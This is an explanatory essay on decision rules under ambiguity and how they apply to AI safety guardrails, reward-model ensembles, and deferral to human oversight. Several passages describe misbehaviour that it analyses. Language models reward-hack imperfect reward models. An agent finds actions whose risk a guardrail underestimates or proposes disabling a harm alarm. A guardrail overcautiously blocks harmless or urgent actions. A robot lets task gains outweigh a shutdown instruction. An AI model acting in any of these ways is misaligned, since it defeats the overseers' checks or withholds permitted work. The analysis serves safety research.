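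Even without a sequence of decisions, updating every distribution in a set can leave the set too wide. If the set contains distributions that no evidence can shift, the interval of probabilities may never narrow, a problem philosophers call inertia. Suppose an agent's set allows every possible bias of a coin, including certain heads and certain tails. After the agent sees 100 heads in a row, its probability of heads still ranges from nearly 0 to 1, because the set contains distributions that are arbitrarily resistant to evidence.

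Alpha-cut updating discards a distribution if the probability it gave to the evidence is less than α times the highest probability given by any distribution in the set, where α is between 0 and 1. It is a yes-or-no version of the likelihood weights described earlier. With α = 0.75, the audit in which 3 of A's 60 reports were worthless would leave error rates from about 3% to 7% and eliminate the rate of 12%.

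With little evidence, the rule can lead the organization to discard values of r too soon. In the example with r between 0.40 and 0.95, a single report of "fault" is most likely if r is 0.40, since most systems are sound. With α = 0.75, the organization then discards every r above 0.60. After a single report of "no fault", it discards every r below 0.66. Either way, it draws a firm conclusion about the evaluator's reliability without checking whether the report was true. It then holds back flagged systems and restricts cleared ones. If r is really 0.40, that plan is worth −0.08, compared with 1.0 for ignoring the report.

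Peden and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent rejects the possibility that a coin is fair after seeing it land heads once. They also tested alpha-cut in simulations of repeated betting. The coin's chance of heads was fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, but the agent did not know it. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads or tails, or abstain. The price of a bet on heads varied at random between 0 and 1, and a bet on tails cost 1 minus that price.

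The precise Bayesian in these simulations started with a uniform distribution over biases. The agents with sets of priors started with probabilities of heads on the first toss ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. They used Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case, which had worked best in earlier tests.

| Agent | Average profit compared with the precise Bayesian |
|---|---|
| Updates every member | Similar for moderate biases, lower for extreme ones |
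| Alpha-cut, α = 0.75 | No significant difference from updating every member |
| Alpha-cut, using only the interval for the more frequent side | Similar for extreme biases, lower for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 |

A single round shows how the loss arises. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.9, eight of nine tosses have landed heads, and a bet on heads costs 0.7. The precise Bayesian assigns heads a probability of 0.82 and correctly bets on heads. An agent that updates every member of its set assigns heads a range of probabilities from 0.08 to 0.98, and its decision rule leads it to bet on tails. The alpha-cut agent also bets on tails.

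The alpha-cut agent can accept a sure loss. When it considers a bet on heads, it raises its lower probability of heads to 0.75 times its upper probability, and it does the same for tails when it considers a bet on tails. After three heads and one tail, these raised lower probabilities are 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. If a ticket on either side costs 0.6 and pays 1, the agent buys both, spending 1.2 to get back 1.

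These results count against this implementation more than against the basic idea. Peden and colleagues report that an agent whose set includes every bias still gives heads a probability interval of 0.75 to 1, even after 200 heads in a row. An agent that compared how well each bias predicted all 200 tosses together would keep only biases above 0.9986. The task also suits the precise Bayesian, because a uniform prior fits a coin that never changes and biases spread evenly around one half. An organization whose evaluators change from year to year faces a harder problem.

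One method with intervals did match the precise Bayesian. It starts from the full range of 0 to 1 and, in this task, uses classical confidence intervals instead of Bayes' rule. It needed an unusually high significance level of 0.5 to match the Bayesian, and it can still lead to inconsistent choices over time. Peden and colleagues found no method that represented ambiguity better than precise Bayesianism without losing some performance or consistency.

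### Infra-Bayesianism

All these methods assume that some distribution in the agent's set is right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose detailed models may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. If the world is more complicated than any of the agent's hypotheses, the usual guarantees that the agent will learn do not apply.

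An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment, because it assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over histories instead of a single distribution. Suppose two teams build the systems. The first team's fault rate never exceeds 0.02, and the second team's faults follow no pattern that the organization can model. A hypothesis that includes the first team's limit and places no limit on the second team's faults is true, even though every complete model the organization could write down is false. The organization values each policy at its lower expectation, so it deploys the first team's systems and holds back the second's.

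So far this is Gamma-maximin with a credal set, except that the agent has many such hypotheses and learns which of them hold. The general theory also changes how the agent updates. The agent does not rescale each distribution after a report, so it keeps a record of how probable that distribution made the evidence. It also adds a constant for the payoff it would have expected from the branches that did not occur.

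This way of counting payoffs solves the earlier problem of the unwanted report. Suppose the organization would restrict a cleared system and has just heard "fault". For each r, it adds the 5.8r − 2.4 that restricting cleared systems would have contributed. Restricting the flagged system contributes 3.4 − 5.8r, so the total is 1.0 whatever r is. Holding back contributes nothing, so the total is 5.8r − 2.4, which could be as low as −0.08. The organization therefore still prefers to restrict the flagged system, as it planned. However, its choice now depends on payoffs in a situation that it knows did not arise, which an agent that considers only the flagged system will find hard to accept.

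### Learning from repeated choices

Kosoy studies this kind of learning in imprecise bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the results. Each arm in the classical version has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In the imprecise version, each arm instead has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary may choose any distribution from the chosen arm's set in every round.

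The agent cannot hope to match the best result in hindsight against such an adversary. Kosoy therefore measures regret against the best lower expectation:

regret after N rounds = N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward).

If the fault probability from deploying some kind of system varies between 0.02 and 0.05, the lower expectation is 5 for deploying and 3 for restricting, so the benchmark is 5 per system. If the probability varies between 0.02 and 0.30, the benchmark is 0. An organization that always held back would then have no regret, even if the adversary never used the worst distributions and deploying would have earned 8 each time. Low regret therefore guarantees only that the agent does about as well as it could have by knowing the credal sets and preparing for the worst.

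Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends a classical method that gives each arm an optimistic score. IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. The agent does well if the optimism is justified, and otherwise learns from results that contradict the hypothesis.

Kosoy proves an upper bound on the algorithm's regret for hypotheses with a linear structure, and another for cases where the best arm beats the others by a clear margin. The bounds depend on the dimension of the problem and on two quantities that describe the geometry of the hypotheses. Lower bounds for special cases show that some dependence on all three is unavoidable. Classical linear bandits are a special case of imprecise ones, and their regret must in general grow at least in proportion to √N, so the same limit applies to imprecise bandits in general.

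For three arms with rewards between −1 and 1, the classical bound says the standard algorithm's regret after N systems is at most 8√(3N ln N) + 9. The organization's payoffs run from −90 to 10, so each unit of regret equals 50 units of utility. The bound therefore allows an average shortfall of 58 per system after 1,000 systems, which is far larger than the differences that matter here, and 2.6 after a million. The algorithm usually does much better than its bound, but it learns by trying each option, which includes deploying systems that turn out to be faulty. An organization may accept this if it decides about thousands of similar systems and can survive the early losses, but a guarantee about averages doesn't help an organization that faces a single irreversible choice.

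## Worst-case and expected-value rules in AI safety

A guarantee about averages is also of little use to someone supervising an AI system if a single action might do irreparable harm. One safeguard is a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. When several theories fit the evidence, the designer must decide whether the guardrail should average their estimates or use the highest. Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on scores from evaluators that disagree.

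### A bound on the probability of harm

Suppose three theories fit the evidence about a proposed action, with posterior probabilities (their probabilities given that evidence) of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The action has a 0.01 chance of doing harm under the first theory, 0.40 under the second and 0.90 under the third. The weighted average chance of harm is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.054, so a guardrail that limits this average to 0.10 allows the action.

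Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses the most pessimistic of the credible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the n-th one if

pₙ ≥ α(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the posterior probabilities down to that rank and α is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept, and blocks the action if that number exceeds the limit. In the example, it keeps the second theory if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and the third if α is at most 0.01.

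The paper proves that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step and the bound is therefore never below the true probability of harm. The table applies this result to the three theories, assuming they were equally probable before the evidence.

| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Action at a limit of 0.10 | Guaranteed chance that the bound holds |
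|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | First | 0.01 | Allowed | About 70% |
| 0.02 | First and second | 0.40 | Blocked | About 94% |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.90 | Blocked | About 98.5% |

The guardrail therefore agrees with averaging only if the designer accepts a weak guarantee.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence does not, on average, count against a true theory. Suppose systems have the fault rate of 0.02 that evaluator A reports, and the only rival theory is B's rate of 0.30. As before, each faulty system multiplies the odds in favour of B's theory by 15, and each sound one multiplies them by 0.714. Since 2% of systems are faulty, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.714 = 1. The odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the starting amount by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Similarly, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls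 below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory always passes the test for any α below that level.

This argument does not require independent observations. When the observations are independent, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler rule that needs no α. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. The three products here are 0.009, 0.036 and 0.009, so the bound is 0.40 and the guardrail blocks the action. But the guarantee holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

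Taking the maximum is especially useful when the evidence cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose "harm" means actual harm under one theory and an alarm's record of harm under the other. As long as the alarm works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities never change. If the agent then proposes to disable the alarm, harm may be certain under the first theory and impossible under the second. If the first theory has a posterior of 0.05, averaging gives a harm probability of 0.05 and allows the action. Taking the maximum gives a bound of 1 for any α up to 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the action.

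### If none of the theories is true

The guarantee holds only if the true theory has some prior probability. Otherwise the bound can be too low, and more data may make the error worse. Suppose the true fault rate is 10%, but an agent considers only two theories, that 2% of systems are faulty and that 30% are, and starts by giving them equal probability. After observing 100 faults in 1,000 systems, the agent would favour the 2% theory by more than a trillion to one, because that theory fits the data less badly. The guardrail would then discard the 30% theory and set the bound at 0.02, one fifth of the true rate. The organization deploys at a fault probability of 0.02 but should restrict at 0.10.

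Averaging fails in the same way, since nearly all of the weight goes to the 2% theory. Keeping the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.30 would have protected the organization, because the interval contains the true rate, which nobody proposed. A simple check of fit would also have helped, because a rate of 2% predicts about 20 faults in 1,000 systems. Finding 100 faults refutes that rate, even though it fits the data much better than its rival.

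For a guardrail in the real world, the set of theories would have to include a correct model of everything that bears on harm. Bengio and colleagues list the use of partial theories as an open problem. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to solve it, using hypotheses that can be true without describing everything. Bengio and colleagues also note that in practice a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

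### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among the ten arms of a bandit for up to 25 rounds. Each arm has some of ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold roughly equal to the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward.

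The results, from 10,000 episodes per setting, depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, and sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the bound to averaging, even though the true theory was always among the candidates.

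It also shows that the condition on α is demanding. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, in the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything. In practice, the bound exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. For large α, however, that good average came from less dangerous actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the harm probability when its true value was 0.5.

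Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.10, because small risks accumulate. If each of 25 actions has a 0.10 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. To keep the total risk at 0.10, the limit per action would have to be about 0.004. At that limit, averaging would also block the action in the three-theory example.

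### Training on several reward models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

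Reward models also disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave noticeably different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Developers can train several such models as an ensemble and combine their scores, for which there are three common rules:

- Mean aggregation uses the average score.
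- Worst-case aggregation uses the lowest score.
- Variance-penalized aggregation uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced these rules to this setting in 2023 and found that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. That year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 8 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 6, the lowest score is −2 and the variance is 16. A second answer gets 5 from all ten. Mean aggregation selects the first answer. Worst-case aggregation selects the second, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above 1/16. Choosing the second answer loses 3 if the eight models are right, while choosing the first loses 7 if the other two are right. With equal trust in all ten models, the first answer is better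 by 1 on average.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how these rules are related. They replace the single score r with a probability distribution over scores and derive two formulas. The first treats training as Bayesian inference. It assumes that an answer with score r is "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is 0. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Averaging over the uncertain score gives an effective reward of

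β ln E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution of scores. The second is the formula for multiplier preferences, with β setting the adversary's penalty:

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

The first formula is never below the mean, and the second is never above it. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formulas become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β), so the second, cautious formula is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The next table shows both formulas applied to the answer on which the ensemble disagrees.

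| β | Bayesian averaging | Penalized worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.65 | 5.05 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.56 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.89 | −1.20 | −10 |
| Close to 0 | 8 | −2 | No lower limit |

Mean and worst-case aggregation are thus the two extremes of the penalized worst case. The variance penalty approximates the values in between, but it can be badly wrong when the scores form two groups. At β = 0.5 it values the answer at −10, although no model in the ensemble scores it below −2. Hahami and colleagues give a similar example, but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

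Bayesian averaging raises the value of an uncertain answer because it assumes that optimality has probability exp(r/β). The usual training objective, expected reward minus the penalty, is linear in the reward, so an expected-utility maximizer uses the plain mean reward and gives uncertain answers no bonus. The cautious formula is also partly arbitrary, because it uses the same β for the training penalty and for the adversary. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles. They report no experiments, so the formulas show what each rule assumes but not which one trains better models.

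An expected-utility maximizer may also have reason to be cautious, because a high score is partly a sign of error. Suppose the true quality of answers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One answer scores 6 with an error variance of 2, and another scores 5 with an error variance of 0.5. If both errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives estimated qualities of 6/(1 + 2) = 2 and 5/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 3.3. The agent should choose the second answer, even if it is not averse to ambiguity. Part of the benefit of penalizing variance may therefore come from Bayesian correction.

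Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to penalize changes to an uncertain answer's probability more heavily during training, rather than to lower the answer's score. In their example with three possible answers, the worst answer has a very uncertain score that may happen to be the highest. Ordinary training from a uniform starting policy made the expected result worse in 39% of simulated cases, compared with 0.15% for training that took the variance into account.

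They also prove that their method is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof sets the limits so that the cautious method has no more room to move than the ordinary one. Staying closer to the starting policy gives up some improvement when the scores are accurate. The proof also assumes that the errors are normally distributed around zero and independent across answers. An ensemble that consistently overrates one kind of answer violates this assumption.

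### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

If every reward model overrates long answers by 3 points, the mean and minimum scores are both 3 points too high. The variance is zero, so the variance penalty is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), proves that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone. Adding 3 to the true quality of long answers and subtracting 3 from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so they fit "long answers are better" and "all the models overrate long answers" equally well. Only outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a test with known answers, can distinguish the two explanations.

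Searching for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score averaged across the evaluating models. Afrin and Shihab show that if v bounds the spread of the average's error, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant error that affects all the answers to a question. For one model with v = 1 and 32 answers, this limit is 2.63. Four models with independent errors would reduce it to 1.32. But in one of their tests, four real models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, as with the correlated judges described earlier, which gives a limit of 2.15.

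They also compared six ways of using a panel of five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the variance penalty each picked one for 13, a negligible difference. The five-model panels did slightly better than single models, and their scores exaggerated the quality of the chosen answers less. The test was small and covered one task, and the generator was weak, solving only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt. It is still a useful check on the idea that a more cautious formula will compensate for similarity among the reward models.

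Before using any of the three rules, a developer also has to put the models' scores on a common scale. Otherwise, a model that scores every answer 5 points lower than the others do will always determine the minimum, even if it ranks the answers in the same order. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training than when they differ only in that final stage.

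### The cost of refusing

A guardrail that blocks every action does no direct harm, so its harm record is a poor measure of its value. Suppose 1,000 proposed actions resemble the one in the three-theory example, and the same theory is true for all of them. The next table compares allowing them all, as averaging does if nobody updates the probabilities, with blocking them all, as the bound does when α is 0.02.

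| True theory | Posterior | Harmful actions if all are allowed | Harmless actions lost if all are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 10 | 990 |
| Second | 0.09 | 400 | 600 |
| Third | 0.01 | 900 | 100 |
| Average | | 54 | 946 |

If a harmless action gains 10 and a harmful one loses 90, as when the organization deploys a system, allowing all the actions gains 4,600 on average. But the average doesn't show the 10% chance that at least 400 of the actions are harmful.

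Learning removes most of that risk if the first harm is tolerable. After one harmful action, the three posteriors become 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, and the average harm probability rises from 0.054 to 0.42. A guardrail that uses the average would then block the next action. If the first harm could be catastrophic, this correction comes too late, and the case for the bound is much stronger.

The cautious guardrail has the opposite problem. If four such actions proved harmless, the second theory's posterior would fall to about 0.013, and with α = 0.02 the guardrail would discard that theory and allow the fifth action. But it blocks the first action, so it never gets this evidence unless someone else supplies it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit this overcaution.

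Blocking an action can also be dangerous. Suppose the action in the example is an emergency repair, and without it a failure will cause harm with probability 0.20 under all three theories. The average harm probability is 0.054 with the repair and 0.20 without it. The guardrail blocks the repair because the repair's bound of 0.40 exceeds the limit of 0.10, and this nearly quadruples the expected probability of harm. Inaction also exceeds the limit, so a guardrail that applied the limit to both options would reject both.

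A guardrail for such cases has to compare the available options, including doing nothing, which a fixed limit on one option's worst case does not do. Gamma-maximin would still reject the repair, because the repair's worst-case probability of harm is 0.40, against 0.20 for waiting. If the guardrail keeps only the first two theories, minimax regret narrowly favours waiting, because waiting adds 0.19 to the probability of harm under the first theory and repairing adds 0.20 under the second. If the failure probability were 0.22 instead, waiting would have a regret of 0.21 and repairing 0.18, so the rule would select the repair.

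### Instructions with more than one reading

Evaluators can also disagree because nobody has said precisely what they should evaluate. Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, gives the example of an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe. The instruction does not mention sarcasm, so it is unclear how to label "That was a brilliant move, genius". If the labels come from a language model that has no information about which reading the designer intended, collecting more of them can make a learner very good at predicting the labels, but it cannot settle whether sarcasm should count as toxic.

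If two readings give different labels to a share D of all comments, the larger of the error rates under the two readings is at least D/2, whatever the learning method and however many labels it uses. This is because any answer on a disputed comment is wrong under at least one reading, so the two error rates add up to at least D. Tossing a coin for each disputed comment achieves exactly D/2 under both readings.

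Anahtarci estimates D by checking how often a language model gives both labels a substantial probability. In one test, a small model, Qwen 2.5–3B, gave both labels a probability of at least 0.20 for 29 of 100 comments. Subtracting a margin of 0.122 for sampling error and halving the result gives a lower bound of 0.084 on the worst-case error rate, with 90% confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a lower bound of zero, as they should.

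A paraphrase of the ambiguous instruction also gave zero, because with that wording the model put nearly all of the probability on one label. A model can be confident about an instruction that people would find ambiguous. The positive result is also limited. When Anahtarci wrote out two possible readings, the labels those readings produced were often not among the ones the model had treated as plausible, so the test did not establish a limit for those two readings. The method measures ambiguity for one model and one wording, and extending it to human disagreement would require evidence from people.

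Worst-case error is the right criterion here if nobody knows which reading is more likely. Suppose D is 0.29, but the organization learns that nine in ten designers who write this instruction want sarcasm to count as toxic. Following that reading has an expected error of 0.029, compared with 0.145 for tossing coins, although the error is 0.29 if this designer is the exception. The easiest remedy is usually to ask the designer. No rule for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models could resolve the ambiguity if the models were all trained on labels from the same unclear instruction.

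### Deferring to people who cannot choose

A guardrail could let a person decide instead of allowing or blocking an action itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) studies a model in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility, which it has to learn from the person's choices.

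Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 8 or −20 to the person. Acting is worth −6 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth 4, because the person allows the action only when it is worth 8. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 4 − 14e, so it is the best option when e is below about 0.29. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 8 expects 8 from acting and only 8(1 − e) from deferring, so it acts on its own. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people sometimes make mistakes, a robot must represent its uncertainty about their utility to remain under their supervision.

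They then argue that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look less reliable than they are, because annotators normally have to choose one of two answers even when they cannot compare them. In one of the paper's examples, a person has two utilities that she does not trade off against each other. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them, and another scores 9.10 and 8.88. Each option is better on one utility, so she has no overall preference. If she has to choose, she may pick at random and reverse her choice the next day. A robot that assumes she can rank all options will treat the reversal as a mistake, raise its estimate of e, and have less reason to defer to her.

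Treating the options as equally good would not solve this, because adding 0.1 to both scores of one option would break a tie, but here each option would still be better on one utility. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people select both options and learning several utilities from such choices. Their rules correspond to maximality and E-admissibility, but use a set of utilities instead of a set of probabilities. Several actions may still be permissible under these rules, in which case the robot needs another way to choose, such as asking the person about the case at hand. Asking helps only if the person can answer in time, and in the emergency repair, waiting would be close to doing nothing.

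For shutdown instructions, the paper proposes a stricter ranking, in which obeying takes priority over any amount of useful work. With ordinary utilities, a large enough gain from finishing a task could outweigh the instruction. Strict priority rules this out, but it causes a problem when the robot is unsure whether it has received such an instruction. If an ambiguous message has a one-in-a-million chance of meaning "shut down", that chance would outweigh everything else the robot could do. The designer would then have to set a probability below which the robot may ignore the possibility, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing α.
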